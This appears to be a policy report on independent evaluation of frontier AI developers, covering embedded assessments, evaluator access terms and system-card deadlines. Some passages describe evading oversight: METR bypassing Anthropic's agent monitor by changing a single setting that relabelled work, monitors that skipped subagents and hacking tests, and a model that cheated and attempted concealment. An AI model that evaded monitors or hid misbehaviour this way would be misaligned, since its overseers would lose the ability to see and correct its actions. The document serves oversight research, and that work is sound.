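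METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. METR based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, so part of the evidence for its independent conclusion came from the company it was evaluating. METR's judgement may well be right, but outsiders can't check it the way they could check a clean measurement.

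METR also found some reassurance in the model's bad behaviour. Its cheating and attempts at concealment were fairly obvious, and OpenAI's monitoring of internal use caught incidents that the company then shared. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It warned that if future models appeared to misbehave much less, they might have learned to hide it, and that an ordinary test before release can't show whether they have. Finding out would take deep access to a company's internal systems, which embedded assessors are meant to have.

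METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. Both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, although it called the arrangement "an excellent step forward".

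### The dispute over short, confidential tests

Developers have good reasons for some of the secrecy. OpenAI argues that non-disclosure agreements let it share information it would otherwise withhold, such as the raw reasoning that METR saw. METR agrees that companies should be able to check reports for accidental leaks. Model versions without safeguards also need protection, and outside testers can lose control of them. In July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's hacking tests acted against real people and organisations. AISI had switched off the developers' filters and given the agents open internet access so that the test would be realistic.

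Sometimes outsiders can't repeat a developer's test. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible. It judged that few organisations outside the big laboratories could do this, so it asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead. They recommended changes, and OpenAI published which ones it adopted and why it rejected others.

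Outside testers often have little time before a release. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra, and SecureBio ended up with four after reducing the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard written by evaluators, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside testers often get just 10 to 14 days' notice.

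Testers can start on an early version of a model, as SecureBio did with GPT-5.6 Sol, and use a shorter period to repeat the most important tests on the final version. Companies can include this in their launch plans. It addresses the best argument for fast testing, which is that the final version exists only shortly before release and every week of delay costs the company sales.

Evaluators mostly accept short tests because they have little choice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". If one evaluator insists on 20 days, the company can invite another. Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

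Evaluators also disagree with developers about who controls the findings. SecureBio lets companies point out confidential business information in its reports, but does not let them remove unfavourable results. It withholds dangerous details itself and states whether the omissions affect its conclusions. SecureBio's approach protects the same secrets as OpenAI's right of approval without letting the developer decide what the public learns about its model.

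Publishing rights don't make evaluators fully independent, though. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its free use of their products and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at the companies. The EU Code bans "financial dependence" but leaves unclear whether free computing power counts. A very strict reading could exclude some of the best evaluators in a field that has few.

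Evaluators have the least power when it matters most, after a bad result. A law could let them block a release, but the evidence may be too uncertain for that, as when a model's time horizon is estimated at either 11 or 270 hours. Companies would also look for the most lenient evaluator. A more modest clause would require the evaluator to send serious findings to the company and a regulator at the same time, and require the company to wait 30 days and answer the findings in writing before release. A regulator with the power to block the model could run its own test during those 30 days.

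## Letting assessors work inside the company

SecureBio and METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol over a remote connection, as most outside testers do. They learned a lot about what the model could do, but little about how OpenAI used it in its own work, which systems its agents could reach or whether anyone monitored those agents. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the developer, usually in its offices, so they can examine its internal systems and records and talk to its staff.

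### Degrees of access

Companies can show outsiders more or less of a model and of the work around it.

| Access | What the assessor can do | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Use the model as any customer does | Does the released product refuse dangerous requests? |
| Extended interface | Question unreleased versions and versions without safeguards, and read the model's raw reasoning | What could the model do if somebody defeated its safeguards? |
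| Model internals | Inspect the weights and the activity inside the model, or retrain it | Does the model have an ability that ordinary questions fail to bring out? |
| Employee-like access | See live systems, logs and documents, and talk to staff | Would the company notice if its own agents misbehaved? |

METR had the extended interface when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need more than an interface, because someone who can only send questions and read answers may miss failures that retraining the model or searching its internals for weaknesses would expose. They also wanted auditors to see a company's code, methods and internal test results.

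Even an assessor with a complete copy of a model's weights could not tell how many agents the company runs, what passwords those agents can use, or who responds to an alarm.

### Why internal use needs employee-like access

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue for letting outside assessors work inside AI companies. They focus on risks from developers' use of their own models. Their best example comes from Anthropic, where METR tested the software that watches the company's agents for harmful behaviour. The software monitored only work labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. METR could change the label by changing a single setting on the machine, and the agent's work then bypassed the monitor.

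METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A remote tester with a copy of the monitor would probably have missed it, because the flaw was in how Anthropic chose which work to send to the monitor. METR also found that the monitor ignored subagents, the helpers that an agent gives parts of its task to. Anthropic fixed that bug within a day.

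A company's own statistics can hide this kind of gap. OpenAI reported that its monitors left less than 0.1 percent of traffic uncovered, but its monitors of agents' reasoning did not run on the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Suppose agents take a million actions, 100 of them dangerous, and monitors cover 99.9 percent of all actions. If the uncovered actions are a random sample, they will usually include none of the dangerous ones, but if all the dangerous actions happen in an uncovered test environment, the company will miss all 100 with the same coverage figure.

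Tests of the finished model can also miss what happened in training. While OpenAI was training o3, the rate at which the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent. If a model later learned to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning, testers who had only the final version would see no sign of them. Assessors therefore want checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. They don't need to work on site for this, since a company can provide checkpoints remotely as easily as finished models. The case for working on site is stronger when assessing monitors, restrictions on agents, and staff, because a company would have to build a replica of its systems for remote testers, who could not easily tell whether it was accurate.

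### Two short pilots

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer at Anthropic in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring system. METR did not report testing what happens after the monitor raises an alarm, and METR and Anthropic had only tentative plans for a follow-up.

In July and August, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and the transcripts were missing an estimated 10 percent of the agents' activity.

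They also had more material than they could read. Charnock and colleagues put it at roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. If all three researchers had read only the board, eight hours a day for six days, they would have had less than half a second per entry. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 in computing credits. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

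The Anthropic pilot involved about 15 working days on site, and the OpenAI investigation about 18. Both showed that outsiders working inside a company can find real faults, but the assessors did not have time to cover everything that matters.

### Seven decisions for the contract

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven decisions: what assessors examine, where they get their information, how long they stay, when they come, on what terms, what they publish, and whom they can turn to if the company ignores them.

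On **scope**, they want assessors to check at least whether monitors would catch a misbehaving agent, whether restrictions would contain it if the monitors failed, and whether the models pursue the aims their developers intend. They know of no outside test of the restrictions on internal agents, although weak restrictions have let agents escape test environments at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Companies may hesitate to allow such tests for security reasons.

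Assessors inside a company can get information from live systems, staff and documents. A policy document describes what the company meant to happen, engineers know what usually happens, and a simulated attack shows how the live system responds. An assessor who uses only one of these sources can't spot discrepancies between them. Each source also has risks. Simulated attacks can set off false alarms, staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations elsewhere, and a court may order a company to disclose documents it has shared. In 2020, for example, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

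The chance that assessors are present when something is wrong depends on the length and timing of their visits. Suppose a gap in a company's monitoring opens at a random time and lasts eight weeks. Assessors who come once a year for three weeks would be there for part of it about 21 percent of the time (11 weeks out of 52). With four one-week visits spread evenly over the year, the chance would be about 69 percent (9 weeks out of 13), though a week may be too short to find anything.

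A regular timetable also gives the company time to tidy up before each visit. Inspectors of nuclear material, drug factories and British restaurants deal with this by arriving unannounced, which is harder at an AI company that has to vet visitors and set up devices for them. Particular events, such as a jump in a model's abilities or a failed safeguard, could also trigger a visit. That sends scarce assessors where they are most useful, but often only the company knows when such an event has happened.

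Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend stationing assessors permanently inside the company. The American nuclear regulator keeps at least two inspectors at every plant, and a banking regulator does something similar at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Inspectors who stay for years may grow too friendly with the people they inspect, so the paper suggests having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings. American meat inspection showed that a constant presence isn't enough on its own.

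The contract should give assessors the same access as employees doing similar work, and the company should have to give a specific reason for refusing anything more. Assessors would disclose conflicts of interest and avoid significant business with the company. To protect trade secrets, they might also have to wait before joining a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. The contract should also protect assessors from lawsuits over tests they ran within the agreed scope.

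**Publication** can range from nothing to a detailed report with evidence. Some contracts might include an exit clause that lets the company block the findings, though the public would still learn that an assessment took place. This would make companies more willing to take part, but it would also let them withhold the worst reports, although readers might draw their own conclusions from the missing findings. Charnock and colleagues prefer detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive details but not findings that embarrass it, and the assessors would state whether the removals affected their conclusions.

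The last decision is how to handle **escalation**. The METR report on Anthropic describes no procedure for what would happen if Anthropic refused to fix a fault. The paper proposes that a named senior employee answer for the company's response, and that serious or unresolved problems go to the board or another oversight body. Later, assessors could take the most serious cases to a government agency. The paper leaves open how serious a problem must be to be escalated. Assessors couldn't stop a training run or a release themselves, so escalation could only expose danger and put pressure on the people who can act.

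### What became of the September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic could remove security secrets, legally privileged material, commercially sensitive details and other parties' confidential information from their reports, but could not remove findings because they were unfavourable. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access.

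Six days later, evaluators said what they thought such pledges should mean. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The letter set five conditions:

- Evaluators must be independent of the company and control their own reports.
- Companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise.
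- Evaluators must be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak to the company's board without a filter.
- Companies must not retaliate, for example through lawsuits, and evaluators' funding should survive an unflattering report.
- Evaluators should have the access of senior employees who do comparable work, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors on 22 September. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the principles included time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

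The largest team comes from Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers. Six people will spend four months inside OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If all six work full time, they will have roughly 500 working days between them, far more than the three researchers had after the Hugging Face attack.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and cheating in its models. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of Transluce's review in unusual detail. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitors. Goodfire, a company that studies what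 happens inside models, will help monitor and debug training. OpenAI described its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, although Goodfire will publish some of them.

The terms of the four agreements differ, and Apollo and Transluce have disclosed the most about theirs. Mowshowitz (2026) collects many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares the terms with what Amodei, Altman and the Forum had called for.

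| Element | September pledges and conditions | OpenAI's November agreements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as employees doing similar work | "Some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers | Partly kept |
| Length | Ongoing, in Anthropic's pledge | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | Lost for now |
| Contact with staff | Candid one-on-one conversations | OpenAI approves whom Apollo and Transluce may talk to | Mostly lost |
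| Statements by staff | Evaluators publish findings and evidence | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or its own proof | Partly kept |
| Redaction | For narrow reasons only | For Apollo, confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; for Transluce, any non-public information | Kept in part for Apollo, mostly lost for Transluce |
| Authorship | Evaluators control their reports | Transluce has editorial control, but may not publish results on internal-only models | Partly kept |
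| Contact with the board | Prompt and unfiltered | Transluce can go directly to a board committee, which gets its unredacted findings | Kept for Transluce |
| Payment | None that depends on findings | Transluce accepts none, though OpenAI pays for computing | Kept for Transluce |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, because internal use is the main reason to embed assessors. Transluce will get access to at least one such model, but the public will see results only for released models. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving its developers, the finding would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is far better than sending it only to the team that built the model, but outsiders would have to trust the committee to act.

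A different rule, which OpenAI calls attestation, covers staff statements. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it, or if Apollo can prove it another way, such as with logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. This protects the company from rumours and could help a regulator, because a false formal statement would be easier to act on than an informal remark. But sometimes the engineer's word will be the only evidence, and then Apollo can't publish the claim unless OpenAI confirms it.

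The list of approved contacts may keep such engineers from speaking at all. If an employee not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. This rule makes it hard for an employee to warn the assessors without the company knowing.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomed the agreements because OpenAI had chosen credible partners and acted voluntarily, but he concluded that they don't fulfil Altman's pledge. Transluce likewise wrote that its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI connected the agreements to the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. He thinks OpenAI has plausibly satisfied the Accord, which is loosely worded and so not hard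 to satisfy.

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objected that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide much of what assessors examine or set different terms for each one. It reported that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October.

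Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story reposted by HeadTopics. Staff may raise concerns on Slack that never reach a formal report. OpenAI has some reason to keep outsiders out, since the same channels mix safety discussions with personal information and business strategy, but it could still open the channels its safety teams use.

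In reply to the criticism, OpenAI said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. It also said that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and help establish good practice. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

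OpenAI didn't need an industry standard to interpret Altman's words, because it knows exactly what its own employees can see. The point about standards still has some merit, since nobody had run an embedded assessment of a frontier developer before March, and the Forum itself wants someone to codify its conditions.

Security is a better justification, particularly for OpenAI's right to approve each assessor. Countries have the same right over individual IAEA inspectors, partly to protect industrial secrets. But security is also a reason to embed assessors, because someone using a company laptop in a supervised room is easier to protect and watch than a remote tester, whose login can be stolen. There is also a real risk that assessors will take ideas to a rival, but they would have to observe a waiting period before joining one, while a departing employee may be free to join immediately.

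"IP protection" is harder to defend as a ground for withholding information, because almost everything worth inspecting at an AI company is intellectual property. A better clause would make the company explain each refusal in writing to the assessors and its board committee. Transluce has secured part of this. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

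The assessors knew these terms fell short when they accepted them. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity, and eight weeks later Transluce announced an agreement that did not meet the letter's conditions on access. In September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. As with testing before release, an evaluator that insists on better terms may get no access at all. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't yet agreed on the details.

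## When a system card must appear

Outsiders need only two dates to check a publication deadline: the day a company released a model and the day it published the system card. Few safety obligations are easier to verify. Embedded assessors, for example, need a contract, weeks of access and staff who will talk to them. But how well a deadline protects people depends on when it falls and on what counts as a release.

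A system card should give outsiders evidence about a model's dangers while that evidence can still change decisions. A hospital can then decide not to buy the model, a government institute can repeat a worrying test, and the company can postpone the launch after criticism. A card published after these decisions is useful mainly for historical research and legal cases.

### Four possible deadlines

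A drafter can set the deadline for the system card before training ends, before release, on release day or some days later. Suppose outsiders need 14 days with a card to find a serious flaw in the company's safety tests.

| When the card appears | Decisions that readers can still influence | Days of public use before outsiders find the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Before training ends | Whether the company trains the model further, and how well it guards the weights | 0 |
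| 30 days before release | Whether the company releases the model, and with which safeguards | 0 |
| On release day | Whether customers adopt the model, and whether the company withdraws it | 14 |
| 22 days after release | Whether existing customers keep using it | 36 |

The earliest deadline isn't necessarily the best. During training, the company can describe only an unfinished model, which may be much weaker than the final one, and a public report would tell rivals about its plans. A confidential report to a regulator would suit this stage better. A card published 30 days before release would describe something closer to the final version, but the company might still change the model before release, and it would lose sales while it waited.

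A release-day deadline is easiest for the company to meet, because it can write the card while it prepares the launch. It also discourages the company from putting off its safety tests until after the launch, since the card has to summarise their results. Google took 22 days to publish a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, which is the figure in the last row.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

By then Google had promised three times to publish this kind of information: at the White House in July 2023, in a G7 code of conduct that October, and in Seoul in May 2024. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes the main promises, which cover what companies should report but set no date.

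Google launched the model on 25 March 2025, according to Promptfoo (2025). Google labelled it "Experimental", but subscribers to its Gemini Advanced service could use it. Within days the model was top of Chatbot Arena, a ranking in which people vote between two anonymous answers, according to *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*. On 2 April, Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Two days later, Google's *The latest AI news we announced in March* (2025) listed the model among the company's biggest updates of the month, but Google still hadn't published a card.

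The six-page card came out on 16 April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". He thought Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have adopted a new policy of withholding results until it had released the model to all users. According to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), Google said any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a detailed technical report once per model family, after general release. A longer report appeared in late June, about three months after the launch.

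Google said it had tested the model before release. If so, it had results on launch day and could have published a summary of them. Otherwise, it had released an untested model to the public. While the card was missing, as Transformer pointed out, outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had done any safety tests. A release-day deadline would have made Google either publish its results or visibly miss the date.

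In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust", according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. In April, it had not answered a question about whether the institute had done so.

Google had a point, because its promise set no deadline. The lawmakers asked Google to fill the gaps by defining deployment as the moment when a model becomes publicly accessible, and by publishing safety reports on a set timetable for every later release.

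### Deadlines in law

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its website by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an older one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", unless the "primary purpose" of the access is to develop or evaluate the model. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a collection of AI laws.

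New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same trigger and definition (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

Under the EU Code of Practice, companies report mainly to the AI Office rather than the public. A company that signs the Code must give the office its Model Report by the time it places the model on the European market. It may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report without delay and the office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The interim report must include the company's case that the risks are acceptable. If Google had needed such a report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the extra time would have run out on 15 April, the day before it published the model's card.

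The office sees some documents earlier. A company must settle its safety framework at least two weeks before it places a model on the market and send it to the office within five business days, which leaves the office about a week with it before release. But companies must publish summaries of their Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and the European Commission set no date for publishing them.

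| Text | Who receives the report | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, G7 and Seoul pledges | The public | None | None |
| California SB 53 | The public | Release | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | The public | Release | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office | Release, or up to 15 business days later | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, under Article 101 of the AI Act |

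None of these texts gives outsiders a finished report before release. In its analysis of SB 53, the California State Assembly described the bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed.

### What counts as a release

A company can miss a deadline without anyone noticing if outsiders can't tell when the deadline fell. It can also avoid the deadline if it gets to decide whether it has released anything.

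In 2025, Google published technical reports only for models that it considered past the experimental stage (Gülen, 2025, *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*). Under such a policy, a company sets its own deadline by choosing when to remove a "preview" or "experimental" label. The label doesn't matter under SB 53, but a company could argue that it released an experimental version primarily so that users could evaluate it, and therefore had not deployed it. That argument would be weak for a model that the company sells to subscribers and advertises as its best. But the act doesn't limit how many people can use a model, or for how long, before an evaluation counts as a deployment, so a court might have to decide what the company's main purpose was.

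*CheckerBench* (2026), a paper that tests whether AI agents can write tools for finding software flaws, uses a simpler rule to date releases. It counts a named public preview as a release but excludes previews restricted to selected partners. Outsiders can apply this rule because they can see when a company opens a model to the public.

A rule that counts from public launch would miss releases to selected customers, which SB 53 covers. Suppose a company gives a model to 20 banks on 1 March, then opens it to everyone and publishes the card on 1 May. The card is on time under that rule but 61 days late under SB 53, unless the banks were mainly evaluating the model. The banks have little reason to tell anyone about the delay. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, and they may be the people most likely to expose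 a late card.

Companies have also claimed that a model is too weak to need a report. In April 2025, OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model" and that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. But as Kahn and Nolan noted, OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. SB 53 relies on training compute instead of the company's judgement, and includes the compute used to modify an earlier model. But outsiders can't easily check that number either.

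It is even harder to decide when an update released under an old name needs a new system card. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Suppose a framework requires a report only when a version scores more than 10 percent higher than the previous one. Five updates of 9 percent each would raise the score by 54 percent (1.09^5) without triggering a report. Drafters could prevent this by requiring developers to compare each update with the last version that had a report.

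Even then, outsiders would need to know which version that was. *Silent Updates* (2026), a paper on how companies disclose changes to models after release, uses OpenAI's card for GPT-5 as an example. In the card, OpenAI calls the models it tested gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Developers can choose dated versions, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI didn't specify which of these it had tested, so an auditor can't match the published safety scores to a particular version. Requiring companies to name the dated version in the card would add almost no work for them.

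The EU Code is stricter on updates. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that materially alters its abilities, for example by training it further or giving it new tools, it must finish a new risk assessment and update the Model Report before making the changed model available. The company still judges whether a change is material, as Google did with Deep Think.

A company that publishes a model's weights clearly deploys it under SB 53, since anyone can then copy and modify it. A release-day deadline is weakest here, because the company can't withdraw the model if readers find something alarming in the card. If the company sells access first and publishes the weights three months later, it apparently doesn't have to publish another card, because the model is neither new nor modified, even though people can now remove its safeguards. Drafters could treat the release of weights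 as a separate trigger and require the card some weeks before the release.

Internal use doesn't trigger a public report, because the company hasn't given the model to a third party. Large developers only send California confidential summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use. A company could use a dangerous model in its own work for six months, publish a card on release day and still meet the deadline. A deadline tied to the start of internal use would cover those months, but outsiders can't see when internal use starts, so an assessor or a regulator would have to check compliance.

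### What a late card costs

Under New York's RAISE Act, a court can impose a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, depending on its severity. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) instead describes the fines as "starting at" $1 million for a first violation. Older summaries may give $10 million and $30 million, the limits before the legislature amended the act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

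In both states, only the attorney general can seek the penalty, and only from a large developer. The penalty applies to any failure to publish a "compliant" document, so a large developer can be fined for an inadequate card as well as a late one. A smaller frontier developer has to publish a basic report but faces no fine under either act for not doing so. Customers can't sue under either act over a missing card.

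The state fines are too small to make a company wait. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue expects a new model to add 5 percent. Each day of delay would cost it about $2.7 million in sales, so a three-week delay to finish the card would cost about $58 million. The fine for launching without the card would be at most $1 million in California. Neither state act makes each late day a separate violation, so the maximum fine could be the same whether a card is one day late or never appears.

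A fine of $3 million for each day the card is missing would make waiting the cheaper choice in this example. New York already has a daily fine for large developers that fail to file a different document, a statement of ownership and contacts, but Davis Wright Tremaine puts it at only $1,000 a day. The EU's maximum fine is high enough to matter, since 3 percent of $20 billion is $600 million.

Small fines may still have some effect, because a late card is easy to prove. A prosecutor would need little more than the dates of the launch announcement and the card, whereas OpenAI and its critics disagreed over GPT-5.3-Codex because they read a paragraph in the framework differently. A company that cares about its reputation might not want to lose such a simple case. California's November suit against OpenAI doesn't involve this kind of case, since it concerns unsafe testing, according to the Los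 Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

### Whether the 2026 law changed the pattern

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so comparing release dates with card dates before and after that day should show whether companies became more punctual. The table covers six releases, five from before the law took effect and one from after.

| Model | Released | Card or safety report | Gap |
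|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | Early 2025 | Published later | Weeks |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | OpenAI declined to publish one | No card |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | By 17 April 2025 | At most 1 day |
| xAI Grok 4 | July 2025 | None by 17 July 2025 | No card at launch |
| OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 0 days |

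The only card from after the law was on time, but so was the card for o3 and o4-mini in 2025. Journalists wrote about most of the 2025 cases because something was missing, so the table probably exaggerates how often companies were late. It includes only one model from 2026 and none from a Chinese or European developer, so it can't show whether the law made a difference.

A larger comparison would first have to define what counts as a release. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 2025)* gives 31 March as the release date, which would shorten Google's delay from 22 days to 16. The comparison would also need enough models. If a third of major releases had no card on release day before the law took effect, then even if the law had no effect, four releases in a row would have same-day cards about 20 percent of the time, and eight in a row about 4 percent of the time. Even eight would not prove that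 SB 53 was the cause, because the EU's duties for new models began five months earlier, in August 2025.

There is better evidence that laws affected safety frameworks. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI released Grok 4 without a card. On 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, the company updated its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) and declared that it complied with the act. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But a company usually updates its framework about once a year and can plan for the date, whereas it has to finish a card in the rush before each launch.

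Providers don't always publish a required document by the legal deadline. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for these providers applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. When enforcement began, researchers had assessed 39 public summaries and found 20 still missing, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

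## What a system card must contain

A company could meet a deadline for publishing a system card with a single page that gives only the model's name and a general statement about safety. Content rules prevent this by listing what the card must include. Outsiders can check whether a card covers each item almost as easily as they can check its publication date, but they need more expertise to judge the quality of the entries.

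### California's two lists

Under SB 53, every frontier developer must put seven items in its transparency report: its website address, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on using it. None of these items is about danger, so a smaller developer could complete the list for a model it had never tested for safety.

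Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow their safety framework. The act, which AGORA reproduces in full, refers only to assessments a developer carries out under its own framework. If the framework calls only for a biology quiz, that quiz is the only assessment the card has to summarise. As under the Seoul commitments, a developer that invited no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

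Legislators wrote in the act's opening findings that some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient, and they called for mandatory, standardized and objective reporting. The act makes reporting mandatory but doesn't standardize it, because each company still decides how to test and how much to put in a summary. It encourages but doesn't require companies to match the industry's best practices.

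Counting items would be a poor way to grade a card, because one that left out only the risk assessment results would still have 10 of the 11. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a scheme for scoring model documentation, uses weights to avoid this problem. Safety evaluations count for 25 percent of the total, critical risks for 20 percent, and naming the model's developer for 1 percent.

### The EU's longer list

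The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires companies that sign it to cover far more in their Model Reports.

| Matter | California's report (large developers) | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The public | The AI Office |
| The model | Release date, languages, kinds of output | Design, abilities, training method and data, versions in use, standing instructions |
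| Uses | Intended uses and restrictions | Past and expected uses, including in building other models |
| Risk assessments | A summary | How the company identified and estimated each risk, and the risk with and without safeguards |
| Test results | A summary | All relevant results, with methods, scoring, elicitation and any human comparison |
| Raw evidence | None | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs per relevant test |
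| Outside evaluators | The extent to which they took part | Their available reports, and the access and resources they had |
| Decision to release | None | Why the risk is acceptable, what would change that, and how the company decided |
| Safeguards | Other steps taken under the framework | Each safeguard and its limitations |
| Plans | None | How the company intends to develop the model over the next six months |

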